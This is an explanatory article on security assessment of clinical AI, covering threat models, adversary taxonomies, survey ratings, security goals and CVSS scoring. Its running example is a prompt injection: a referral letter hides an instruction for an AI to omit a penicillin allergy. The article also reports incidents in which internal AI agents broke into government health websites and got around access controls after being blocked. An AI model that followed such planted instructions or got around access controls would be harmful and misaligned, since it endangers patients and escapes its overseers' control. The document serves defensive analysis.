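# Security assessment of AI systems in health care

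## What do "secure" and "trusted" mean for an AI system in health care?

Security assessment of clinical AI means finding out what a machine-learning tool does when somebody tries to make it leak data, fail or stop. "Clinical AI" covers software that uses machine learning for diagnosis, treatment, monitoring, documentation or patient advice, whether or not it is legally a medical device. Manufacturers, regulators, hospitals and independent testers all do this work. The assessments draw on two older fields, computer security and medical device safety, which use some of the same words differently, including "risk", "threat" and above all "trusted". It helps to define these words before looking at any attack.

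### The tools and what they touch

Image readers take a scan and return a finding or a probability, and they can rely on several connected systems to do so. *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), a study by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes a hypothetical radiology practice that wants help spotting osteoporosis on X-rays. The scanner sends each image by cable to a workstation, where the radiologist enters the patient's name, age, sex and body mass index. The workstation sends the image and everything except the name to a cloud server, which hosts the model and returns a probability of disease. The radiologist then makes the diagnosis. The patient's file goes into one cloud database, in case a trial requires an audit of the diagnosis, and a pseudonymised copy goes into another, which data scientists use to improve the model. The tool therefore involves data on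 current patients and on the former patients whose images trained it, spread across a workstation, a server and several databases.

Prediction models use the structured data in a patient's record (vital signs, blood results, diagnosis codes) to calculate a score, such as the patient's chance of developing sepsis. They need a live feed from the record system and usually a way to send alerts back to it. Note-writing tools, called ambient AI in the industry, capture speech at the bedside or in the consulting room and draft the entry for the record. Pennic (2026), in *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*, reports the launch of one for ward nurses in Florida. Chatbots receive whatever a patient types, and also the patient's file if the hospital has linked the chatbot to its patient portal.

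Agents are language models with permission to call other software and act through it. In October 2026 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health record systems, launched a feature that lets its AI agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' apps. The feature also works for agents that health care organisations build themselves (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). In August 2026 Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to go live with an Epic tool that pulls insights from patient records for office visits, according to Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*.

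The record assistant is an invented example of a hospital AI system with all these kinds of connections. It is a language model that reads the electronic health record, which contains clinicians' notes, test results, medication lists, scanned letters from other hospitals, and the messages patients send through the portal. It can call three outside tools: a search over treatment guidelines, a drug-interaction service run by another company, and a booking system. Clinicians ask it for summaries and draft letters, and patients ask it what their results mean and when their next appointment is. A doctor has to sign any prescription it drafts, but it can query the drug service or book an appointment without anyone signing off.

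*AI Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes real health care assistants as combining speech recognition, language models for drafting, retrieval over guidelines and hospital policies, and tools that extract medications, problems and test results. It also points out that notes, scanned documents and patient messages may contain text that the hospital did not write and cannot vouch for, and that this text can include instructions that the model wrongly follows. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

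### Basic vocabulary

Suppose someone sends the hospital a referral letter containing an instruction, in tiny pale type, for any AI that reads it to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of summaries. All five basic terms apply to that letter. The definitions of vulnerability and risk below follow Health Canada's *Guidance Document* (2019), which sets out what the Canadian regulator expects from device makers on cybersecurity.

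| Term | Meaning | In the record assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system, its procedures or its internal controls that somebody could exploit or something could trigger | The model cannot reliably tell text it should summarise from text it should obey |
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could do harm through unauthorised access, disclosure, alteration or destruction of information, or loss of service | An outsider sends in a letter with hidden instructions |
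| Exploit | A worked-out way of using a particular vulnerability | The wording and placement that make the model drop the allergy |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The chance that the summary leads to a penicillin prescription, taken together with how bad the reaction would be |
| Control | A measure that lowers a risk | The screen shows the allergy list straight from the database, whatever the model writes |

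Health Canada's definition of a threat is narrower than the one in the table because it covers only what could affect health and safety. A leaked psychiatric note that injures nobody would not be a threat under that definition, though any hospital's security team would treat it as one.

Security specialists describe what an attacker might damage in terms of three goals. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people and systems entitled to it. The record assistant breaches confidentiality by telling one patient about another's HIV test. Integrity means that data and software stay accurate, complete and free of improper changes. The missing allergy is a failure of integrity. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. An attacker could disrupt availability by flooding the assistant with requests during a night shift, so that the ward cannot get its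 handover summaries.

For AI systems, integrity needs a broader definition than Health Canada's, one that also covers outputs. In the allergy case, nobody has altered the record, the model or the hospital's software. The letter came in by the normal route and the allergy is still in the database, but the output is wrong. An assessor who checks only stored files and program code for tampering will find no problem.

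### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm from any cause, and security is the part of it that concerns harm somebody is trying to bring about. If the record assistant makes up a dose, as language models sometimes do, that is a safety problem with no attacker involved. If it gives the same wrong dose because an attacker planted an instruction, that is also a security problem. The harm to the patient is the same, but the remedy differs because an attacker will look for a way around a fix.

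Not everyone uses intent to distinguish safety from security. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, use the direction of harm instead, so that safety means preventing harm from the system and security means preventing harm to it. The two tests mostly agree but differ on misuse. If someone gets the record assistant to write convincing scam messages without tampering with it, Steinmetz and colleagues would classify the case as a safety problem, while the intent test classifies it as a security problem. Health Canada's definition of "threat source" doesn't fit the intent test neatly either, because it includes situations that trigger a vulnerability by accident. For assessment, the intent test is probably more useful, because the choice between sampling ordinary cases and searching for bad ones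 depends on intent.

Medical device makers already had a safety process when security became a concern. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, requires them to identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI, 2019) added security to that process in its technical report TIR57. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) adapts the report's diagram of how security and safety risks overlap. One circle contains all security risks, and the other contains risks of harm to patients, which ISO 14971 covers. Only security risks in the overlap count as patient-safety risks.

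| Part of the diagram | Infusion pump with a remote control | Record assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Security risk only | A stranger listens in on the wireless link | One patient sees another's diagnosis |
| Overlap | A stranger sends a command for too much insulin | Planted text removes an allergy from a summary |
| Patient harm only | A worn part delivers the wrong dose | The model makes up a dose unprompted |

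Health Canada gives eavesdropping and false commands as examples of attacks on an insulin pump. Eavesdropping discloses data but injures nobody, so it is handled only in the security process. A false command can cause hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), so it also goes through the safety process. Encrypting the pump's communication link addresses both attacks.

Jung and Son, who compared regulatory documents from Korea, the United States and the European Union, think that considering only the overlap excludes too many threats. A manufacturer that assesses risk only under ISO 14971 may give low priority to a clearly identified threat because it seems unlikely to injure anyone. Jung and Son's examples include ransomware on a hospital's image archive and bulk data theft. Health Canada similarly has authority over a data breach only if a patient is harmed, and other breaches fall under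 privacy law.

One of Jung and Son's cases supports this less well than they suggest. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer disclosed wireless vulnerabilities in Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps and recommended replacing older devices, although they knew of no confirmed injury. Jung and Son read this as action taken before the usual safety threshold was met. But risk under the safety standard already includes the probability of harm, and a stranger who can change an insulin dose could clearly harm the patient, so the pumps were in the overlap from the start. The filter looks like a serious problem for leaks and outages, but much less of one for attacks on treatment.

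The overlap also changes with how staff use the system. An outage of the record assistant is a nuisance while nurses still read the notes themselves. Once a ward depends on the summaries for handover, the same outage can delay treatment, so the risk now falls in the overlap even though the software has not changed.

Adding security measures can also make care less safe. Health Canada describes an X-ray machine whose password keeps out unauthorised users but may also keep out the staff who need it in an emergency, so the designer has to add an emergency mode. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), which interprets the European rules, warns that weak access control on a cardiac implant could let an attacker change how it works, while overly strict control could shut out an emergency team. It also warns against hiding personal data by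 blanking a screen that displays vital signs.

### Why average accuracy says little about security

Evaluations of clinical AI usually report average performance, the share of right answers on a test set that resembles the patients the tool will meet. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, and y for the right answer. The average error is

R(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ],

where E is the average over patients drawn at random, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An attacker does not draw at random. Let S be the set of changes δ that the attacker is able to make to an input. The error that matters is then

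R_adv(f) = E[ max over δ in S of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ],

which counts a failure for a patient if any available change produces one. Leaving the input alone is always available, so R_adv is never lower than R. Nothing in the definitions keeps the two close together, and a model with R at 1% can have R_adv at 100%.

Suppose, for example, that one message in a million would make the record assistant disclose another patient's file, and that the hospital tests it on 10,000 ordinary messages. The test has only about a 1% chance of including such a message, so the assistant will almost certainly pass with a perfect score. But an attacker who finds one such message can send it as often as they like.

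Steinmetz and colleagues' rating scheme for AI systems has separate four-level scales for how well developers have measured performance and for safety and security. A tool can therefore be at the highest level for performance measurement and the lowest for safety and security, which means nobody has considered its security.

The attacker's freedom to choose also complicates the definition of risk. An engineer can use past failures to estimate the probability that a valve will wear out, but the probability of an attack depends on what somebody decides to do and on whether ready-made attack tools are in circulation. When data are missing, Health Canada accepts a "reasonable worst-case estimate", though it prefers that manufacturers use a vulnerability scoring system. The Medical Device Coordination Group suggests that manufacturers may have to treat an attack through a known vulnerability as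 foreseeable, particularly if nothing in the device's surroundings blocks it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the "trusted" component

In everyday use, "trust" describes a person's attitude toward something they rely on. Steinmetz and colleagues define trust in AI as a user's willingness to take the system's results into account when making decisions. Trustworthiness is how well the system serves a given task and the needs of its users. Steinmetz and colleagues want users' trust to match the system's trustworthiness, which they call calibrated trust, and they add that users need more evidence when the stakes are higher.

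In *Not someone, but something*, an opinion paper on medical AI, Beger (2025) doubts that "trust" means the same thing for machines as it does for people. A patient who trusts a doctor relies on someone who can notice fear and who will answer for a mistake. Relying on an AI tool is closer to betting that other people designed, tested and installed it well. If Beger is right, evidence about the tool's design has to justify relying on it, in place of the character and professional oath that justify trusting a doctor.

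In security engineering, a "trusted" component is one that security depends on, whether or not it is reliable. Anderson (1996), in *The Trusted Computing Base*, part of a security policy for clinical information systems, states that "a trusted component is one which can break security". The example is a clinician who has heard something in confidence. She can now harm the patient by revealing it, and the patient depends on her not to. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and procedures that enforce the security policy, so an attacker has to subvert at least one of them to break it. Usage within the field varies somewhat. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* describes a trusted system as one that can be relied on to meet the needs in the policy, which is closer to "trustworthy". The same text stresses that a system must be trusted *for* something, so it is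 useful to ask what the record assistant is trusted for.

How much the hospital has to trust the model depends on how it builds the system. In one design, the model can open every file, and its instructions tell it to discuss only the file of the patient who has logged in. The hospital is then trusting the model, in Anderson's sense, to keep patients apart, and one successful injected instruction breaks the policy. In another design, ordinary access-control software gives the model only that patient's file, so it cannot leak anyone else's. The model could still pass that file to the outside drug service, but the hospital is trusting it with much less. *AI Agent Systems* describes similar limits, including read-only access, templates for actions and granting only the permissions a task needs. Each limit makes the model less "trusted" in the engineer's sense and gives staff better grounds for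 trusting it in the everyday sense.

A tool can be secure and still distrusted. For example, radiologists might ignore an image reader because they cannot see how it reaches its answers, even if it runs on an isolated network, uses signed updates, and has a clean report from outside security testers. Beger reports this kind of hesitation among clinicians. The radiologists may be right, since security is only part of what makes a tool trustworthy, and a well-defended model that misses fractures should not be relied on much.

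A system that is trusted but insecure is more worrying. Nurses who have found the record assistant's summaries accurate for six months will trust it, which is reasonable on the evidence they have. But if the hospital chose the design in which the model can open every file, and never tested it with planted instructions, the assistant has been insecure the whole time. Six months of accurate summaries are little evidence of security, because perhaps nobody attacked the system. The two designs also look identical to the nurses. Anderson's policy therefore called for independent experts to evaluate any system that handles personal health information, rather than relying on an equipment salesman's word that it was secure.

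## Who might attack clinical AI, and how?

A threat model is a written account of what an assessor wants to protect, who might attack it, what the attacker knows and can do, and what counts as success for the attacker. Assessors write it before testing because it determines which tests are worth running. A hospital worried about thieves copying its database will run different tests from one worried about hidden instructions in referral letters.

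Assessors usually examine the system before considering who might attack it. They diagram how data moves, mark where it passes between parties that should not automatically trust each other, and list what could go wrong at each of those points.

### Drawing the system

*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) models cyber threats to a remote monitoring service. Patients wear sensors that measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A phone app sends the readings to the medical institution's central system, which stores them and queries a machine-learning model. Doctors use the model's predictions in their decisions, and patients can get recommendations from it. The institution builds and trains the model itself.

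Jaal and Bahsi use STRIDE, a Microsoft method based on a data flow diagram. The diagram has symbols for external entities (people and outside services), processes (software that does something with data), data stores, and the flows between them. Their diagram contains two entities, ten processes, two stores and 25 flows. Four of the processes are for machine learning, and they prepare the data, train the model, tune it and monitor its performance. Nine of the flows and one of the stores, the registry of finished model versions, are also for machine learning.

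Next they draw six security boundaries, three of them around the machine-learning parts. Labelled data crosses a boundary between preparation and training, because different teams may handle the two steps and an attacker could do a lot of damage by changing labels. The trained model then goes to tuning without crossing a boundary. Jaal and Bahsi assume the institution's own procedures protect that step, so they don't look for threats there.

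Each letter of STRIDE stands for a category of threat, and all six categories apply to the record assistant, the invented hospital system from the previous section.

| Category | Meaning | In the record assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or system | A fake server answers in place of the drug-interaction service |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Somebody edits the treatment guidelines that the assistant searches |
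| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | A user denies cancelling an appointment, and the log shows only the assistant's own account |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone not entitled to it | The assistant sends a whole patient file to the drug service, which needs only the medication list |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | A flood of long questions stops the ward from getting summaries |
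| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | Text in one patient's message makes the assistant open another patient's file |

An assessor checks a process for all six types of threat, and a data store for all but spoofing and elevation of privilege. The assessor checks a data flow only for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity only for spoofing and repudiation.

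The choice of symbol therefore affects which threats the analysis covers. Some earlier studies drew the machine-learning model as an external entity. Neither tampering nor information disclosure applies to entities, so anyone who follows the method from there will never ask whether an attacker could replace the model or steal it. Jaal and Bahsi draw the registry as a data store, so their analysis includes both threats.

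The flow of patient data to the model, for example, is open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Tampering could mean an evasion attack, in which small changes to the input produce a wrong prediction. Information disclosure means eavesdropping on patient data. An eavesdropper who collects enough queries and answers can also build an imitation of the model and practise attacks on it. Denial of service means flooding the model with requests until doctors can't get predictions.

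Jaal and Bahsi identify 18 threats to the machine-learning parts. Eight target the model or its training data with methods specific to machine learning, and the other ten are conventional. Real attacks often need both kinds. For example, an attacker trying to copy a model by querying it thousands of times may first have to bypass an ordinary access control that limits the number of queries.

Jaal and Bahsi recruited four experts through their own professional networks to review the results. The experts agreed that the threats were relevant, but together they named several missing ones, including rogue employees, physical attacks and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi missed rogue employees because of how they drew the boundaries. An employee who alters the model between training and tuning acts entirely inside a zone that the method treats as safe. The case study also does not rank the threats, and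 it covers only models built in-house. A hospital that buys a product or rents a cloud service has to add threats from its suppliers.

### Lists of AI-specific threats

A referral letter containing an instruction for an AI assistant to leave out a penicillin allergy doesn't clearly fit any STRIDE category. It isn't tampering, because the letter contains exactly what its sender wrote. Elevation of privilege is probably the nearest fit, since text with no authority ends up directing the assistant. But assessors using STRIDE don't check data flows for elevation of privilege, so an assessor who examined only the flow of incoming letters could miss the problem.

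Assessors fill such gaps with lists of known attacks on AI. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security flaws, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition covers prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, leakage of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), weaknesses in the search index that feeds the model, misinformation, and unbounded consumption of computing resources.

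Checking the diagram against this list reveals problems that are easy to overlook with STRIDE. Prompt injection applies wherever outside text reaches the record assistant, including the drug service's replies as well as letters and portal messages. Excessive agency means that a model has more tools or permissions than its job needs, which raises the question of whether the assistant should book appointments without a person's approval. Improper output handling applies if the booking system carries out whatever the model sends without checking it. Misinformation is unusual on a security list because it needs no attacker.

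MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a larger catalogue called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and by the techniques used for each, and it includes case studies. It is more useful than the OWASP list for following one attack from start to finish. In the allergy example, the sender finds out which assistant the hospital uses, tests wordings on a similar model, gets the letter into the record, and waits for a clinician to ask for a summary. The hospital can screen incoming letters, but it can't stop anyone from practising on a similar model.

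Both lists are based on attacks that people have already thought of. They don't show where a particular hospital's data goes, so they are better for checking a diagram than for replacing one.

### Seven kinds of adversary

None of these methods establishes who would want to attack. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort the possible attackers on health care AI into seven kinds in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), which has since been revised to include newer work.

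| Adversary | Possible aims | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Insurance fraud, sick leave, hiding a stigmatised condition | Supplies some of the data and can type prompts into chatbots |
| Health care practitioner | Billing for services never given, justifying unnecessary tests | Sees both the inputs and the first outputs |
| Cloud provider of machine learning | Extracting patient records | May control the training data or the model itself |
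| Third-party organisation, such as an insurer | Changing predictions that affect its profits | Little access, so it probably needs a partner |
| Health care researcher | Corrupting a trial or study, for instance in a drug company's interest | Creates datasets and models that others build on |
| Rival company | Discrediting a competitor or copying its model | Knows the field and can often guess how the product works |
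| Cybercriminal | Ransom or other profit | Exploits old hospital software and can plant instructions in documents or web pages |

Chang and colleagues group hostile states with cybercriminals, although a state may want to injure a particular official rather than make money. They mention that former US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly had the wireless function of his pacemaker disabled for fear of terrorists. The table also has no good category for people who want to hurt someone they know. An abusive partner who knows a patient's portal password could harm the patient through the record assistant, but is not a patient, an insider or a criminal gang.

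Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about a model. With white-box access, they know everything about it, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). With gray-box access, they know some details, such as the type of model and the kind of data. With black-box access, they can only see its outputs. Chang and colleagues also distinguish six capabilities: controlling training data, controlling the model, changing the inputs of a deployed model, sending it queries, seeing its explanations, and planting content in outside sources that the system later retrieves. The attacker's goal is to compromise integrity, confidentiality or availability.

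Together, these make a threat model short enough to test. In the allergy letter example, the attacker is an outsider with black-box knowledge who can only place text in a document that the assistant will read, and who succeeds if a summary leaves out a recorded allergy. Assuming white-box knowledge instead would make the test much harder to pass, but fewer real attackers have that knowledge.

### What researchers have studied

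Chang and colleagues reviewed 109 studies that tested attacks or defences on at least one health care dataset. About 39% dealt with evasion attacks and only about 7% with availability. About 36% of the studies covered image-based diagnosis, while 2%, or roughly two papers, covered disease-risk prediction. They found no attacks on surgical robots or on AI that guides surgeons during an operation.

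The interest in images partly reflects the market. Radiology accounts for 76% of the AI products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Chang and colleagues. Convenience probably matters too. Privacy law keeps most patient data from security researchers, so they must use public data, and ethical concerns make it hard to attack systems in real use.

If a tool that predicts sepsis from blood results has no published attacks against it, the reason is far more likely to be that almost nobody has tried than that the tool is robust, because the whole category has only two papers. These counts are also weak evidence of what attackers prefer. Criminals regularly use ransomware against hospitals, which is an attack on availability, yet availability is the goal that researchers on clinical AI have studied least. A manufacturer that took its threat list from the literature would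 be badly prepared for an outage, even if it were well prepared for altered X-rays.

### What practitioners consider realistic

To compare these threat models with experience on the ward, Chang and colleagues surveyed 106 health care workers in the United States. Most of the AI they had encountered was routine, most often in features of the electronic health record (64.2%), followed by administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing (47.2%). Relatively few had encountered AI in medical imaging, the area with the most security research. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because most of the sample were nurses, pharmacists, therapists and managers, few of whom would work with imaging AI.

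The survey asked how realistic eight threat scenarios were. Chang and colleagues single out four that respondents found especially plausible: cloud providers looking at patient data improperly, insurers and similar organisations manipulating predictions, companies attacking a rival's system, and criminals using malware to disrupt AI. Billing fraud by practitioners was among the other four, though it is the best documented in court. In 2024 the US Department of Justice charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over health care fraud with $1.6 billion in actual losses. But this kind of fraud long predates AI and doesn't depend on it.

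Respondents also rated how feasible it would be for each adversary to gain certain capabilities on their own, from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible). These are the average ratings:

| Adversary | Alter training data | Reach the model's internals | Alter input data | Obtain the AI's output | See its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.19 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 4.93 | 3.90 |
| Practitioner | 4.78 | 3.25 | 4.58 | 5.65 | 5.09 |
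| Cloud provider | 4.92 | 4.69 | 4.53 | 4.75 | 4.82 |
| Health care organisation | 4.16 | 3.59 | 4.01 | 5.02 | 4.69 |
| Researcher | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.34 | 5.13 | 5.18 |
| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.44 | 4.09 |
| Cybercriminal | 5.14 | 4.94 | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.88 |

Patients rank as the weakest adversary, and Chang and colleagues conclude that defenders should pay more attention to people and organisations that already have access to systems and data. This seems right for attacks that alter training data, where patients scored 2.19 and cybercriminals 5.14. A patient ordinarily enters a hospital's training set only as one record among thousands.

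The 2.40 rating for altering input data is much less convincing. Patients write the portal messages that the record assistant reads, describe their symptoms to chatbots, wear the sensors in Jaal and Bahsi's monitoring service, and bring in letters from elsewhere. Patients routinely supply the input to tools like these, so the rating should be close to 7. Respondents may have taken the question to mean changing a blood result in the hospital's database, which a patient can't easily do. Chang and colleagues' taxonomy is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because it includes patients who use crafted prompts to get past a medical chatbot's safety rules. An assessor who used the ratings to set priorities would examine a language-model tool's most exposed input last.

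These ratings have other weaknesses. Chang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to complete questionnaires and relies largely on what they report about themselves. Only one respondent (0.9%) was a health care IT administrator. Respondents thought it slightly harder for a cloud provider to reach a model's internals (4.69) than for a cybercriminal (4.94), although a provider that hosts a model has those internals on its own machines. The ratings are best read as a record of what clinical staff worry about, and even the concern that respondents chose most often, inaccurate AI caused by poor data, does not require an attacker.

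### Incidents, demonstrations and scenarios

Breaches of ordinary health care IT are well documented. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that a breach at MediSecure, one of two companies that delivered electronic prescriptions in Australia until late 2023, affected about 12.9 million people, almost half the population. In June 2026 the medical software supplier Medilink found that someone had got into the platform it uses for remote support. Medilink's *Security Notification* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder reached patient records. These breaches matter when assessing clinical AI, even though they were not attacks on AI, because the record assistant would depend on the same kinds of supplier and connection.

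The evidence of attacks on clinical AI itself comes from researchers' tests and a hypothetical scenario. Chang and colleagues cite a March 2026 Axios report about researchers looking for flaws who used fairly simple prompts to trick a real product, a bot that prescribes medicine. In Chang and colleagues' own experiments, several language models obeyed fake clinical alerts in a simulated record system with no real patients. The letter about the penicillin allergy is only a scenario. A laboratory result shows that an attack can work under the stated conditions, but not that anyone outside the laboratory has the access or the motive to carry it out.

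In one documented incident, the attacker was an AI system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released by the Australian government. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

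OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it handled the response. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and that nobody had asked the agent to break in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

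None of Chang and colleagues' seven adversaries fits this case. OpenAI was not a rival of Services Australia or its cloud provider, and no person wanted the data badly enough to steal it. A threat model based on motives would probably have ranked the portal near the bottom, since criminals have little use for aggregate figures on health spending. STRIDE would have worked better because it starts from the component instead of the attacker's motive. If strangers can give a server instructions, that is elevation of privilege, whoever they are. Reading the server's program files is information disclosure, and adding a file is tampering.

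The case also does not fit easily with the idea that security is about intended harm. Steinmetz and colleagues instead distinguish security from safety by the direction of harm, which makes the breach a security failure of the portal and a safety failure of the agent. Both descriptions seem useful, and a hospital may need both for a single product. The record assistant might look for a way around an access control it meets while carrying out a legitimate request, so the threat model should include the hospital's own agents as possible sources of attack.

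A second case suggests that the Medicare breach was not an isolated event. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that another internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI has not named. After the site blocked its first request, the model got around the access controls. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. A second AI model grading the work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem.

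The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reviewed its own logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing incident reports lack this kind of evidence. They draw largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's prompts, written reasoning and browsing history. A short list of public incidents is therefore weak evidence that attacks on clinical AI are rare. If someone planted an instruction in a referral letter that made the model omit an allergy from its summary, staff without access to the logs would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake.

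## How can a security goal be stated and scored?

Nobody can test the claim that the record assistant is secure, because the claim doesn't specify what would count as evidence against it. A threat model helps by specifying the attacker and the attacker's goal, but a tester also needs to know how many successful attacks are too many and how long a good result stays valid.

In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) recommend that assessors write down measurable security goals in advance and list the parts of the system that the goals cover. They have not yet tried this on a real system, and they name kinds of goal, such as "adversarial resilience", but don't write one out in full. A goal that a tester can use probably needs six parts: an asset, an adversary, a forbidden outcome, a measure, a threshold and a period. Here is one goal each for altered medical advice, leaked records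 and lost access, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Altered medical advice | Leaked records | Lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The allergies listed in summaries | Every file except that of the patient who has logged in | Handover summaries for the wards |
| Adversary | An outsider who can get up to 20 letters into a patient's record and can't see inside the model | A patient with a portal account who can send 10,000 messages | An outsider who controls 500 portal accounts |
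| Forbidden outcome | A summary leaves out a recorded allergy | Anything from another patient's file appears in a reply or in a request to an outside tool | A nurse waits more than five minutes for a summary |
| Measure | Share of planted letters that work | Number of disclosures | Minutes with waits that long |
| Threshold | At most 1 in 1,000 | None | At most 10 minutes in a night shift |
| Period | Six months, or until the model changes | Three months, or until the access rules change | One year, or until the number of users doubles |

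The thresholds take different forms because the weaknesses differ. Some planted letters will probably succeed whatever the hospital does, so the first goal allows a small success rate. Access-control software can keep patients' files apart, so the second goal allows no leaks. The third goal's threshold is in minutes because a short wait at handover does little harm, but a long one could delay treatment.

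A rate also needs a limit on the number of attempts. Suppose each letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others. With 20 letters, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 1,000 letters, it is about 63%. An assistant that meets the threshold could still be easy to defeat if nobody limits how many letters one sender can add.

### Why a goal needs a period and conditions

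Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation proves that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Years without an attack on the record assistant would therefore not confirm that it is secure. They would not refute the claim that it is insecure either, because that claim has no deadline. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't show that the password is safe or refute someone who calls it unsafe.

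Let Y be the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and let X be the set of systems with a particular defence.

- "The defence is sufficient" means that X lies inside Y. Someone can refute this by finding a system that has the defence and suffered an attack anyway.
- "The defence is necessary" means that Y lies inside X. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that lacks the defence and will never suffer a bad outcome. Nobody can observe that a system belongs to Y, so no evidence can refute the claim.

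Evidence can therefore show that a defence is needed, but never that it is unnecessary. A hospital might add a prompt filter after one incident and an approval step after the next, and no number of years without an incident would show that it could drop either. Herley thinks this leads to waste and leaves no principled way to rank defences by importance.

Written goals solve part of the problem because a tester can observe whether a system meets them, but meeting them may not be enough to prevent harm. If the first goal covers only letters and an attacker uses a portal message instead, the assistant can meet its threshold and still leave out the penicillin allergy. Herley describes this as the attacker stepping outside the model. The assessor then has to add a goal.

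A security goal stated as a threshold can be shown to be false. If the target is 1 in 1,000 and 30 of 1,000 planted letters work, the assistant has clearly missed it. A pass supports the claim only for the adversary and period tested, with a sampling error that depends on the number of attempts. Whether 1 in 1,000 is strict enough depends on how much harm the hospital will accept, which the test doesn't measure.

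Vague conditions can make a security claim impossible to refute. Herley's example is a claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker", since anyone can blame a failed attack on a lack of motivation. A claim is easier to test if it states when a defence should make a visible difference. For instance, a hospital could claim that doctors who see a tampered summary prescribe penicillin less often if the screen also shows the allergy list straight from the database. If a large enough trial found no difference, the claim would be wrong.

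Herley admits that this remedy has limits. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't prove that a defence is useless. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a comparison would need millions of users over several years, and few hospitals could wait that long. Attack tests avoid some of this problem by creating the rare condition on purpose, though they can't show how often it would occur in practice.

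### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Assessors usually list more weaknesses than they can test thoroughly, so they rank them before testing. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an American non-profit for security incident teams, owns the system. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

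FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines a base score that reflects only features of the flaw that stay the same over time and from one site to another. Half of the calculation concerns exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85; neighbouring network 0.62; local access 0.55; physical contact 0.20 |
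| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions, such as exact timing | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low (an ordinary user) 0.62; high (an administrator) 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

The constant 8.22 only sets the scale. E is 3.89 with the easiest value for every factor and about 0.12 with the hardest. The weights for privileges apply when the damage stays within the vulnerable system's own security domain, a case FIRST calls "scope unchanged".

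The other half is impact. The analyst rates the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56), and then calculates

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

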